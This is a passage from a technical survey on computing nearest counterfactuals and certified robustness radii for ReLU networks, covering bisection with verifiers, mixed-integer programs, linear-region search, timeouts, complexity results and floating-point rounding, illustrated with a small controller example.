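In their experiments they use a single neighbour and a limit of 1, so the counterfactual must be no farther from the nearest observed case than that case is from its own nearest neighbour. Suppose the log of the small controller contains the states (1, 1), (1.1, 1), (1.6, 1) and (1.7, 1). Under L∞, each is 0.1 from its nearest neighbour, so a counterfactual must lie within 0.1 of a logged state. This excludes (4/3, 4/3), which is 1/3 from the nearest logged state. The nearest remaining counterfactual is (1.5, 1), at distance 0.5.

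This requirement slows an already slow search, so Tsiourvas and colleagues also restrict which linear regions they search. They call a region "live" if it contains at least one observed input with the desired decision, and they search only the few live regions closest to the starting input. But a linear region can be far larger than the cluster of data inside it. In the small controller, all inputs with both measurements positive form one region, so a single logged "speed up" state there makes (4/3, 4/3) an acceptable answer.

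The tests used one income dataset and two credit datasets, with 20 starting inputs for each network and continuous features scaled from 0 to 1. On the income data, with 50 neurons per layer, searching five live regions gave an average L2 distance of 0.36, and an outlier test flagged 35% of the answers. Adding the Local Outlier Factor requirement raised the distance to 0.44 and reduced the outliers to 20%. With 100 neurons per layer, the requirement raised the distance from 0.45 to 0.51 and reduced the outliers from 25% to 10%. On the credit data, the live regions alone produced no outliers, and the extra requirement increased the distance by up to 0.11 with no measurable benefit.

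The samples are small, and the drop from 35% to 20% is a difference of three answers. The experiment also cannot show how much distance the restriction to live regions adds, because that would require a comparison with the true nearest counterfactual, and the unrestricted solver reached its 60-second limit. On the smallest income network, the unrestricted solver's best answers were on average 1.90 away, much farther than those of the restricted search.

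*CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner measurement, because its solver does find the nearest counterfactual. It then repeats the search, also requiring the new prediction to be reliable, judged by how well the network predicts similar cases in data held back from training. This requirement cannot shorten the distance, since it only removes candidates. For a network trained on Californian house prices, the average distance rose from 0.02 to 0.21, while a plausibility score based on the Local Outlier Factor rose from 0.38 to 0.72. On German credit data, the distance rose from 1.69 to 2.58 and the score from 0.50 to 1.00. These are the method's most favourable results, taken from the setting with the best plausibility.

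Bilkhoo and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement, which sets one standard of reliability for all inputs and ignores which cases are similar. On the housing data, this moved the counterfactual further past the boundary, raising its distance slightly to 0.03, but brought it no closer to real cases. Its plausibility score was 0.36, no better than before.

Requiring a realistic counterfactual may be worthwhile for a person who wants advice on a loan, even if it increases the distance tenfold, but it is dangerous for an engineer who wants a robustness radius. With the four logged states above, the engineer could conclude from the answer of 0.5 that the controller slows down until some measurement has moved by 0.5, but it stops slowing down at (4/3, 4/3). A state that is missing from the log may still occur, and nobody has tested it. Valid ranges and physical links don't create this risk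 if they are correct, because they remove only states that cannot happen.

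## Finding the nearest input that changes the result

Once an engineer has chosen a distance measure and set the valid input ranges, finding the nearest counterfactual means finding an input that changes the decision and proving that no closer input does. Researchers have done this by querying a verifier at successive radii, using a solver to minimise the distance directly, or checking the network's linear regions one at a time.

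### Bisection on the radius

Bisection finds the robustness radius by repeating the yes-or-no query described earlier at different distances from x0. It keeps a lower end, within which no counterexample exists, and an upper end, within which at least one does:

1. Set the lower end to 0 and the upper end to the distance of any known counterexample.
2. Ask the verifier whether the decision stays the same at every input within the midpoint of the two ends.
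3. If the verdict is "proven", raise the lower end to the midpoint. If it is "falsified", reduce the upper end to the midpoint.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the gap between the ends is no larger than the chosen precision.

The ball of radius r is the set of inputs within distance r of x0, whatever its shape. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so a proof for one ball covers all smaller balls, just as a proof for one square covers every square inside it. As the radius grows, the verdict therefore changes only once, from "proven" to "falsified". Each query shows whether the midpoint lies below or above that change, so the robustness radius always stays between the two ends of the search interval.

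For the small controller at (1, 1), an upper end of 1 is safe because the output at (2, 2) is 2. Under L∞, the search then runs as follows:

| Radius queried | Output at the worst corner | Verdict | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | falsified | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | proven | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.125 | falsified | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | −0.0625 | proven | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
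| 0.34375 | 0.03125 | falsified | 0.3125 to 0.34375 |
| 0.328125 | −0.015625 | proven | 0.328125 to 0.34375 |

Each query halves the interval containing the true radius, 1/3, so ten queries reduce its width from 1 to 1/1024, just under 0.001.

Step 3 doesn't use the position of the counterexample, which may lie well inside the ball. At radius 0.5, the verifier might return (1.4, 1.3), where the output is 0.1. That input is 0.4 from (1, 1), so the upper end can drop to 0.4 instead of 0.5. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses the counterexample's distance this way. The new upper end is never above the midpoint, but it equals the midpoint if the verifier returns the corner (1.5, 1.5).

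The verifier might happen to return (4/3, 4/3) straight away. The upper end would then be exact, but the lower end would still be 0, and only a "proven" verdict can raise it. An engineer who suspects that the upper end is already nearly exact can query a radius 0.001 below it. A "proven" verdict ends the search at once, while a "falsified" one may shorten the interval by little more than 0.001.

Mohammadi and colleagues start with a very small distance, increase it exponentially until they find a counterfactual, and then bisect. For the small controller, starting at 0.05 and doubling would give "proven" at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and "falsified" at 0.4, which leaves the interval from 0.2 to 0.4 to bisect. This can take more queries, but they all cover small balls, where it is easier to put tight limits on each hidden unit's values.

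The distance is precise, but the input at that distance may not be unique. If x2 were measured in a unit twice as large, (1.5, 1) and (1, 2) would be equally close to (1, 1) under L1. A search could then return either point, or any point on the line between them, and report the same radius. An engineer who concluded from the answer that x1 matters and x2 doesn't would be reading too much into it.

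### How much a gradient attack misses

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used bisection to measure how close a strong gradient attack comes to the nearest misclassified image. They used Reluplex, an early complete verifier for ReLU networks, on a network that had 24 units in each hidden layer and recognised handwritten MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. For each of ten images, they searched for the nearest image that the network would classify as each of the nine other digits, for 90 searches in total. Each search started with the distance found by the attack as its upper bound and stopped at a precision of 0.001.

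Under L∞, with pixel values from 0 to 1, 38 of the 90 searches finished. Their mean distance was 0.038, compared with 0.042 for the attack. The finished searches were probably the easier ones, since the attack's mean distance over all 90 was 0.063.

Carlini and colleagues conclude that attacks of this kind are close to optimal. That is fair on average, but they also say that in many cases the nearest image was 30% or 40% closer than the best one the attack found. If it is 40% closer, using the attack's distance as the robustness radius overstates the radius by two thirds.

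The attack missed nearer images because gradient descent follows the local slope and stops at the first minimum it reaches. A network with one input is enough to show the problem. Suppose it computes

0.5 x − 1 + 3 ReLU(−x − 0.5),

and the search starts at x = 0, where the output is −1. The slope there is 0.5, so a search that tries to raise the output moves right and reaches zero at x = 2. But the output is also zero at x = −1, which is only half as far away. The search never goes there because the output falls at first on that side, and starts to rise only beyond x = −0.5.

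Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in the worst cases, where the gradient at first led away from the nearest image. When they started with a small step from the original image towards the nearest one, which they already knew, gradient descent found it. Random steps did not help much. With one input, a random step goes the right way half the time, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so very few random directions point towards the nearest image.

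They also tested adversarial training, which trains a network on images made by an attack. In the 35 searches that finished for both the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one, the mean distance to the nearest misclassified image rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (They also call this a 423% improvement, but the increase is 323%.) An attack alone could not have shown this, because a defence may make attacks fail without moving the nearest misclassified image. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the distance fell, by 12.8% on average.

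Reluplex supported only L∞, so the L1 searches used |x| = ReLU(2x) − x to express the size of each pixel's change. This is exact, but it adds a ReLU unit for every pixel. Only six of the 90 searches on the ordinary network finished under L1.

### Distance as the objective of a mixed-integer program

Bisection treats the verifier as a black box and calls it many times. The alternative is to write the network as a set of constraints and have a solver minimise the distance directly. The layers' weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLU units need special treatment. A mixed-integer program can represent these units exactly, using linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers.

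Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use the following encoding. Let z be the input to a unit, with z between a negative number l and a positive number u, and let y be its output. The constraints are

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u a

y ≤ z − l (1 − a)

a = 0 or a = 1.

The lines y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z keep y from falling below ReLU(z), and the two lines containing a keep it from rising above ReLU(z). If a = 0, the third line becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0. The second line then requires z to be zero or negative, and the fourth, y ≤ z − l, holds automatically because z is at least l. If a = 1, the fourth line becomes y ≤ z, so y must equal z. The first line then requires z to be zero or positive, and the third, y ≤ u, holds automatically. So a records whether the unit is off or on, and y = ReLU(z) in both cases.

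Take the unit ReLU(x1) in the small controller, and limit the search to inputs within 2 of (1, 1) under L∞. Then x1 lies between −1 and 3, and the constraints are

y1 ≥ 0

y1 ≥ x1

y1 ≤ 3 a1

y1 ≤ x1 + 1 − a1

a1 = 0 or a1 = 1.

At x1 = 2, setting a1 = 0 would require y1 to be at most 0 and at least 2, so a1 must be 1, and the remaining lines give y1 = 2. At x1 = −0.5, setting a1 = 1 would require y1 to be at most −0.5 and at least 0, so a1 must be 0 and y1 is 0.

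The other unit gets the same constraints with x2, y2 and a2. The whole problem is then to

minimise t subject to −t ≤ x1 − 1 ≤ t, −t ≤ x2 − 1 ≤ t and 2 y1 + y2 − 4 ≥ 0,

together with the constraints for both units.

Solvers usually begin by allowing a1 and a2 to take any value between 0 and 1. The result is a linear program, which is easy to solve, but its answer is only a lower bound on the distance. In the example, this relaxation allows y1 to be as large as 3(x1 + 1)/4, so at x1 = 1 it can reach 1.5, while the true value is 1. The same holds for y2, so the relaxed output at (1, 1) can be as high as 0.5, and the lower bound is 0.

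The solver then splits the problem into cases:

- With a1 = 0, the unit for x1 contributes nothing and y2 is at most 3, so the output cannot reach zero. The solver discards this case.
- With a1 = 1 and a2 still free, the lower bound rises to 2/11, or about 0.18.
- With a1 = 1 and a2 = 0, x2 must be zero or less, so the distance is at least 1.
- With a1 = 1 and a2 = 1, the program is exact, and its minimum is 1/3, at (4/3, 4/3).

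No other case allows a distance below 1, so 1/3 is the minimum. The list of cases proves that no nearer input changes the result, and the last case gives the input at that distance.

The number of cases can double with every unit that might be either on or off, but units that cannot switch within the search region need no yes-or-no variable. The output at (2, 2) is positive, so the engineer already knows of a counterexample at distance 1 and can limit the search to inputs at most that far away. In that region, neither measurement falls below zero, so both units pass on their inputs and one linear program gives the answer without splitting into cases.

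This is largely why the method can handle big networks. Tjeng and colleagues compute the limits l and u for every unit in advance. They start with a quick method that tracks ranges from layer to layer, then use a slower, tighter one only for the units it leaves undecided. In one image classifier with 4,804 ReLU units, an average of only 121 could switch when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. Checking whether any such change could alter the label took 3.5 seconds on average. When they computed the limits over all possible images rather than only those within 0.1, the average rose to 58 seconds, not counting a one-off calculation of about an hour.

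A network's training also affects how long the search takes. A classifier with the same architecture but different training had 546 units that could switch and took 136 seconds on average.

Tjeng and colleagues report that their program found the minimum distance two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex under L∞. They compared the two on small digit classifiers with 20 units in each hidden layer, and took the times for Reluplex from another group's paper. A different computer could explain part of the gap, but is unlikely to explain a factor of a hundred. They tested their largest network, with 107,496 units, at a fixed distance, so its size is little evidence of how far the search for a minimum can scale.

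Changing the distance measure changes only the objective. For L∞, a single variable t bounds every change, as in the example. For L1, the change in each input has its own bound, and the solver minimises the sum of these bounds. For L2, the objective is the sum of squared changes, which requires a solver that accepts quadratic objectives. None of the three needs additional yes-or-no variables, whereas Reluplex needed an extra ReLU unit per pixel for L1.

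A program that minimises the distance has one disadvantage compared with bisection. Its search has no maximum distance set in advance, so the limits l and u must hold over the whole range of valid inputs unless someone supplies a counterexample. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore combine the methods, using the same encoding but searching one distance interval at a time and recomputing the limits for each interval. They report that this ran even faster than a gradient-based search on networks of the size used in loan or bail decisions.

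Exact answers also show where attacks tend to fail. Tjeng and colleagues compared their exact results with those of a standard gradient attack on a classifier trained to resist changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. The attack found misclassified images within that distance for 39% of the test images, but such images existed for 49%. It was most likely to miss one when the nearest misclassified image was almost 0.4 away. Bisection ends with similar queries, whose radii are only slightly larger than the distance to the nearest counterexample. An attack that quickly settles the early "falsified" queries may therefore be of little help with the late ones.

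### Searching the linear regions

Within one linear region, finding the nearest counterfactual is easy, because the network computes a single linear formula there. Doing this for every region and taking the smallest distance gives the nearest counterfactual overall. The small controller has four regions, depending on which measurements are positive. From (1, 1), under L2, they give:

| Region | Formula for the output | Nearest counterfactual in the region | Distance |
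|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 both positive | 2 x1 + x2 − 4 | (1.4, 1.2) | 0.45 |
| x1 positive, x2 zero or less | 2 x1 − 4 | (2, 0) | 1.41 |
| x1 zero or less, x2 positive | x2 − 4 | (0, 4) | 3.16 |
| x1 and x2 both zero or less | −4 | none | – |

The nearest counterfactual is (1.4, 1.2), in agreement with the formula for L2.

*PICE* (Villani, Albini and colleagues, 2024) does this for ReLU networks in general. A network with n units has 2^n combinations of "on" and "off", but many of them match no input. The algorithm fixes the units of a layer one by one and uses a linear program to check whether any values satisfy the choices so far. If the first three units of a layer cannot be off, on and on, it skips every combination that begins that way. It then checks which combinations are compatible across layers, cuts each remaining region along the decision boundary, and finds the closest piece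 with the desired decision. The paper proves that the result is the nearest counterfactual under L2 whenever one exists.

(They also write that the method of Mohammadi and colleagues does not guarantee a minimum. That seems too harsh. The encoding is exact, and bisection can bring the distance as close to the minimum as the user likes, so the difference is between the minimum and a value within a chosen precision of it.)

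The proof is expensive. Villani and colleagues used networks with three layers of seven units, and a counterfactual took 64 seconds on an income dataset and 42 seconds on a lending dataset. They also tried two ways of examining fewer regions, both of which give up the guarantee:

| Regions examined | Income data: seconds | Income data: mean L2 distance | Lending data: seconds | Lending data: mean L2 distance |
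|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.064 | 42 | 0.015 |
| Those hit by random points near the starting input | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Those that contain observed data | 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.5 | 0.015 |

On the lending data, the answers from random sampling were on average about 300 times as far away as the true nearest ones. Restricting the search to regions with observed data made no measurable difference to the mean distance. Tsiourvas and colleagues, who searched only these "live" regions, could not check this because they had no exact answers to compare with. The tests covered only two datasets and networks of 21 units, so they don't show that the restriction is safe in general, but they suggest that it often increases the distance only slightly.

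The distances in the table treat categories such as occupation as if they could take fractional values. When Villani and colleagues converted the answers to valid categories, the exact method's advantage over the gradient-based method of Wachter and colleagues shrank. On the income data, the mean distance was 6.76 for the exact method and 7.01 for the gradient-based one, using a measure suited to mixed data. The proof of minimality does not cover the converted answers. This problem does not arise for controllers that take only continuous measurements.

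*Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections* (Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh, 2018) instead uses linear regions to find an explanation that describes a whole set of acceptable changes. In its example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that a debt-to-income ratio 10% lower would have been enough. The applicant returns with a ratio 11% lower and expects to get the loan, but a single counterfactual input doesn't guarantee that.

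They therefore look for a correction that is minimal, stable and symbolic. A correction is minimal if no other suitable correction is closer to the original input. It is stable if every input within a distance e of the corrected input also gets the desired decision. It is symbolic if it consists of a connected set of changes, described by linear constraints, instead of a single change.

Requiring stability moves the counterfactual away from the decision boundary. For the small controller under L∞, the nearest counterfactual (4/3, 4/3) is not stable for any e, because the slightest decrease in either measurement makes the controller slow down again. For e = 0.1, the nearest stable counterfactual is about (1.43, 1.43), where the lowest output within 0.1 is zero. Its distance from the original input is 0.43, exactly 0.1 more than the robustness radius.

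The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues first uses a gradient attack to find one acceptable input. The pattern of units that are on and off at that input defines the linear region around it, and the algorithm keeps the part of that region with the desired decision. It then flips one unit at a time to get a neighboring region. If a linear program finds an input with the desired decision on the face between the old region and the new one, their acceptable parts connect, and the algorithm adds the new part. It continues until it runs out of connected regions or reaches a limit, usually 100. Finally, it fits a simple shape, such as a triangle or a box, inside the collected regions and enlarges it as far as it can.

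On the small controller, the attack might start from (1.5, 1), where both units are on. Turning off the unit for x2 leads to the face x2 = 0, which contains acceptable inputs such as (3, 0), so the algorithm adds the region below that face. Turning off the unit for x1 leads to the face x1 = 0, where (0, 5) is acceptable, so the algorithm also adds the region beyond that face.

Every input in the final shape has the desired decision, which is a stronger guarantee than a single counterfactual provides. But the shape is not guaranteed to be the nearest one, because the starting point came from the attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that a stable correction may exist even when the search fails to find one.

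The method was tested on networks that judge mortgage applications, predict how hard a theorem is to prove, and recognise drawings of a cat. Given 100 rejected inputs for each task, it found stable corrections for 85 mortgage applications, 81 theorems and 75 drawings. The networks had between 800 and 4,096 ReLU units, and a search took on average about 20 minutes for a mortgage application, 2 minutes for a theorem and 13 minutes for a drawing. Less than 2% of that time went on solving linear programs. Most of the rest went on setting them up through a slow software interface, so a better implementation could be much faster.

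### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Distance measures | What it proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection with a complete verifier | L∞ directly; L1 with an extra ReLU unit for each input | The robustness radius lies between two known values | About ten queries to go from a gap of 1 to one of 0.001 |
| Mixed-integer program | L1 and L∞; L2 with a quadratic solver | The returned input is the nearest | One search, whose worst case doubles with each unit that can switch |
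| All linear regions (PICE) | L2 | The returned input is the nearest | About a minute with 21 units |
| Connected regions (Zhang and colleagues) | Weighted L1, or L0 for the drawings | Every input in the returned set has the desired decision | 2 to 20 minutes with 800 to 4,096 units |

These guarantees assume that the search finishes and that rounding errors don't change the result. The running times are not directly comparable because the networks, computers and tasks differed.

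Bisection works with any complete verifier, so it can use better verifiers as they become available. Its main limitation is that many verifiers accept only linear constraints on the inputs, which can describe an L∞ or L1 ball exactly but not an L2 ball, because it is round. For L2, a mixed-integer program with a quadratic objective is the more natural choice.

Listing all the regions makes most sense when the controller is very small and an engineer needs many explanations. The list depends only on the network, so the engineer could compute it once and use it for every state in a log.

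### Reusing work between queries

Bisection repeats much work because verifiers normally start each query from scratch, even though the queries use the same network and starting input and differ only in the radius. Elsaleh and colleagues keep some of the information the verifier derived from earlier queries.

A complete verifier splits a query into cases by fixing hidden units as on or off. If it proves that a combination of these settings allows no counterexample, that combination is called a conflict. For example, when the verifier checks the small controller within distance 2 of (1, 1), the output is at most 3 − 4 = −1 if the unit for x1 is off, so "the unit for x1 is off" is a conflict by itself. It remains a conflict at any smaller radius, because a smaller ball contains no new inputs. At a larger radius, it may stop being a conflict. Within distance 4, the unit for x1 is off at (−1,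 5), but the output there is 1.

A query can therefore inherit conflicts only from earlier queries with larger radii. Before the verifier examines a case in detail, a separate program checks it against the stored conflicts. The check may rule out the case, or show that some other unit must be on or must be off.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this to the verifier Marabou and searched for the robustness radius of each of 1,000 MNIST images, to a precision of 0.001. The mean time per image fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35, and the number of searches that finished within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.

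The order of the queries may partly explain why the gain is not larger. After a "proven" verdict, bisection moves to larger radii, so it cannot reuse the conflicts from that query, even though together they rule out the entire ball. In the run on the small controller, the query at 0.3125 could inherit conflicts from the queries at 0.5 and 0.375 but not from 0.25. The useful conflicts come mainly from "falsified" queries, which stop as soon as they find a counterexample and may leave many cases unexamined. On average, a search recorded 107 conflicts, but inherited conflicts ruled out a case or settled a unit only about eight times.

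The same technique did better on a task without this problem. When a verifier cannot settle a query in time, it can split the input region in half and try each half. Both halves lie inside the original region, so the verifier can reuse every conflict it found in that region. On queries of this kind about a spacecraft docking system, the mean time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92 times.

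Even with reuse, 815 of the 1,000 searches for the robustness radius ran out of time before the two ends were within 0.001 of each other.

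## What is guaranteed when the verifier is slow, incomplete or inexact

A search that runs out of time usually still bounds the robustness radius. If it has found a counterfactual at distance u and proved that none lies closer than l, the radius is between l and u. A finished search also gives bounds, but closer together. Bisection stops when u − l reaches the chosen precision, and a mixed-integer solver stops when l and u are equal up to its tolerances.

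### What an unfinished search still proves

As with single verdicts, an outsider can check u but has to trust the verifier for l. An "unknown" verdict changes neither.

Suppose the verifier returns "falsified" at radius 0.5 and "proven" at 0.25 in the bisection for the small controller at (1, 1), then times out at 0.375. The interval is still 0.25 to 0.5. A script that counted the timeout as "falsified" would lower the upper bound u to 0.375 without a counterfactual at that distance. If it counted the timeout as "proven", it would raise the lower bound l to 0.375, which is too high because the true radius is 1/3. It makes more sense to try a radius on each side of 0.375. "Proven" at 0.3125 and "falsified" at 0.4375 would halve the interval, even though 0.375 stays unresolved.

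A mixed-integer solver also gives both a lower bound l and an upper bound u whenever it stops. If it stopped on the small controller after ruling out the case where the unit for x1 is off, its lower bound would be 2/11, and the known counterexample (2, 2) would give an upper bound of 1. A search through the linear regions that stops halfway gives u but no l, unless it visited the regions in order of their distance from the starting input.

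A report of an unfinished search should give both distances, the counterfactual, the distance measure and the time limit. For example, it could say, "Under L∞, the controller does not slow down at (1.4375, 1.4375), which is 0.4375 from (1, 1). It slows down at every point within 0.3125 of (1, 1). The verifier timed out at 0.375 after 60 seconds." If an engineer reports only u, readers will probably take it for the robustness radius.

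In the experiment by Elsaleh and colleagues, averaging only the searches that finished would bias the result toward the easier images. Averaging l and u separately over all 1,000 images would give a wider interval, but the true mean radius would lie within it.

### Why the gap can be expensive to close

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a short certificate for a "yes" answer. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the certificate is the counterexample. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one, so a method that always solved it quickly could be used to solve them all quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

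A logical formula can be translated into a network. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. The clause "a or b" fails only when both are 0. The unit ReLU(1 − a − b) outputs 1 for that combination and 0 for the other three. A network that sums one such unit per clause outputs 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula.

However, values between 0 and 1 can make every clause's unit output 0 even when the formula has no solution. For example, the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" cannot all hold, but all four units output 0 at a = b = 0.5. The network therefore has a second output, the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, which is zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether both outputs can be zero could also decide quickly whether any such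 formula has a solution. The verification competition uses 100 networks of this general kind to test whether verifiers are correct, because the right answers are known in advance.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, showed that even approximating the robustness radius can be hard. An algorithm that computes a lower bound l on the radius r guarantees a ratio of k if r is at most k times l for every network. They proved that, under L1, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of neurons n can guarantee a ratio of 0.99 ln n, unless P = NP. For 1,000 neurons this ratio is about 6.8, but the theorem is asymptotic, so the figure only indicates the scale.

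Weng and colleagues start their proof from set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the given sets as possible. Earlier work had shown that set cover is hard to approximate this well, and they translate it into a question about robustness.

The theorem covers only the worst case under L1. It rules out a guarantee such as "always within a factor of two" for any fast method, but l and u may still be close, or even equal, for a particular controller. Computing both shows how close they are.

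### Cheap bounds from both sides

The one-input network used earlier to show how gradient attacks fail computes

0.5 x − 1 + 3 ReLU(−x − 0.5).

From x = 0, the attack finds x = 2, so u = 2, although x = −1 is nearer.

Bounding the two parts of the formula separately gives a quick lower bound. Within distance r of zero, 0.5 x − 1 is at most 0.5 r − 1, and for r above 0.5 the ReLU term is at most 3(r − 0.5). The sum of these bounds is 3.5 r − 2.5, which is negative when r is below 5/7, so l = 0.71. This lower bound is loose because no single input makes both parts as large as possible, which is also why the range-based bound on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) − 0.5 is loose.

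A better method replaces the ReLU with a straight line that lies above it. A mixed-integer solver produces the same line when it relaxes its binary variables. At r = 0.8, the input to the unit lies between −1.3 and 0.3, and the line is 0.3(z + 1.3)/1.6. Substituting z = −x − 0.5 and adding the rest of the formula gives −0.55 − 0.0625x, which is at most −0.5 on the whole interval. Because x stays in the formula, both parts are evaluated at the same input instead of being maximized separately.

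| Radius | True maximum output | Bound from separate ranges | Bound from the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.65 | −0.05 | −0.65 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The straight-line bound is negative at every radius below 1, so l = 1. If the attack starts again from x = −0.6, it moves left and reaches x = −1, so u = 1 as well. The search is finished, and no solver had to split anything into cases. (The straight-line bound is exact here because there is only one hidden unit and its output weight is positive. In larger networks, the approximations usually leave a gap.)

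A limit on the slope also gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. The output has to rise by 1 and never changes faster than 2.5 per unit of x, so no counterfactual lies within 0.4. But the limit has to be proved. Someone who estimated it from sample points between −0.5 and 2 would get 0.5 and conclude that no counterfactual lies within 2. Weng and colleagues therefore label CLEVER, an earlier method that samples slopes, as uncertified.

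Fast-Lin applies straight-line bounds layer by layer and bisects on the radius. On a two-layer digit classifier with 20 units per layer, the exact L∞ distance averaged 0.078. The lower bound l averaged 0.031, so the exact distance was 2.5 times l. The upper bound u, from an attack, averaged 0.081, which was 4% too high. With three layers, the exact distance was 3 times l, and u was 19% too high.

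The exact distance could not be computed for networks with 1,024 units per layer. The ratio of the upper bound u to the lower bound l was 4.2 for two layers and 6.7 for three, and computing l took 0.16 and 1.1 seconds per image, respectively. Without the exact distance, it is impossible to tell how much of this gap comes from l being too low and how much from u being too high.

### How far verified explanations reach

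*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) changes the definition of an explanation to allow for timeouts. It starts from the local version of the sufficient-feature explanation, a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the same class as long as the other features change by at most ε. To show that every feature in the set is necessary, the verifier must find a counterfactual each time one more feature is allowed to change. If it times out instead, the usual algorithms keep the feature in the explanation and don't distinguish it from features for which a counterfactual was found.

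FaVeX, an algorithm by De Palma and colleagues, sorts features into "invariants", for which the verifier has proved that the class cannot change; "counterfactuals", for which it has found an input with a different class; and "unknowns". It also lets the unknowns vary in later queries, which enlarges the input region and makes counterfactuals easier to find.

In one example, a small network classifies breast tumours from nine features. The usual method finds a counterfactual for feature 6, times out on features 7 and 9, and proves feature 8 invariant. When feature 7, left unknown by the timeout, is also allowed to vary, the verifier finds counterfactuals for both 8 and 9. Feature 8 is therefore no longer invariant, although the network and input are the same. The labels depend on the verifier, its time limit and the order of the features, so a report of such an explanation should state all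 three.

FaVeX also has a faster way to search for counterfactuals, called the restricted-space attack. Each query usually allows one more feature to change than the last. The attack starts from the most promising input found so far, keeps the earlier features at their values in that input, and varies only the new one. On the small controller with ε = 0.4, suppose x2 may change first. The largest output is −0.6, at (1, 1.4), so the decision stays the same. When x1 may change too, the attack keeps x2 at 1.4 and finds a counterfactual as soon as x1 reaches 1.3. However, (1.3, 1.4) is 0.4 from (1, 1), farther than the nearest counterfactual.

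The two larger networks in the tests were image classifiers with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLU units. Earlier work had found explanations with no unnecessary features only for networks with 20 to 60 units. With 60 seconds per query, the average results were:

| ReLU units | Images | Definition | Pixels with a counterfactual | Undecided pixels | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Digits | Usual | 0 | 248 | 45 |
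| 25,000 | Digits | New | 160 | 94 | 10 |
| 25,000 | Objects | Usual | 0 | 461 | 150 |
| 25,000 | Objects | New | 210 | 252 | 19 |
| 230,000 | Digits | Usual | 0 | 452 | 239 |
| 230,000 | Digits | New | 207 | 249 | 74 |
| 230,000 | Objects | Usual | 0 | 731 | 425 |
| 230,000 | Objects | New | 467 | 266 | 109 |

The restricted-space attack helped most on digits. On the larger network, adding it raised the number of pixels with a counterfactual from 151 to 196 and cut the time from 152 to 90 minutes. On the object images, it made almost no difference.

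These figures come from ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one. Both networks were trained to be easier to verify, and the tests allowed larger changes than that training was meant to withstand, so counterfactuals were probably more common than at smaller distances. The counterfactuals are not necessarily the nearest ones, but finding one shows that the robustness radius is at most ε. The proof for the invariants also shows that every counterfactual within ε must change at least one of the remaining pixels.

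Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%), on networks with up to 138 million parameters. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The list of tools with incorrect results includes α,β-CROWN, with one incorrect result or missing counterexample, and NeuralSAT, with 94. Vibecheck is not on the list.

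A 94% success rate on single queries can mean a much lower rate for radius searches, which need several queries to finish. If each of ten queries had an independent 94% chance of finishing, about 54% of searches would finish. In practice, the queries are not independent, and those near the true radius are often the hardest. But controllers tend to be much smaller than image classifiers. One set of control problems in the competition uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, even with the system's dynamics built in.

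### Rounding at the boundary

Even a finished search can return an input that does not change the decision, because the nearest counterfactual usually lies exactly on the decision boundary, where a tiny error can reverse the sign of the output.

Some of these errors come from mixed-integer solvers, which accept constraints that are violated by a small amount, commonly up to one millionth. For the small controller, such a solver could return (1.333333, 1.333333) as the nearest counterfactual, although the output there is −0.000001 and the controller still slows down.

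Tolerances can also make two contradictory verdicts both look correct. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so one verifier could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to satisfy the precondition exactly and recomputed the output with a fixed version of the same software. Counterexamples in a separate borderline category still earned points, but they no longer counted against another tool's proof.

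The deployed network also rounds, and its result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a network computes x1 + x2 + x3 − 0.6, and a controller speeds up only if the output is positive. In double precision, at (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), adding from left to right gives about 10⁻¹⁶, so the controller speeds up. Adding x2 and x3 first gives exactly zero, so it doesn't.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warns that an attacker could use rounding to get a bad network past a verifier. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier gives correct bounds on the network's output in exact arithmetic. A practically sound one would also cover every output the deployed network can produce, which can vary with precision, hardware, software and the number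 of inputs processed together.

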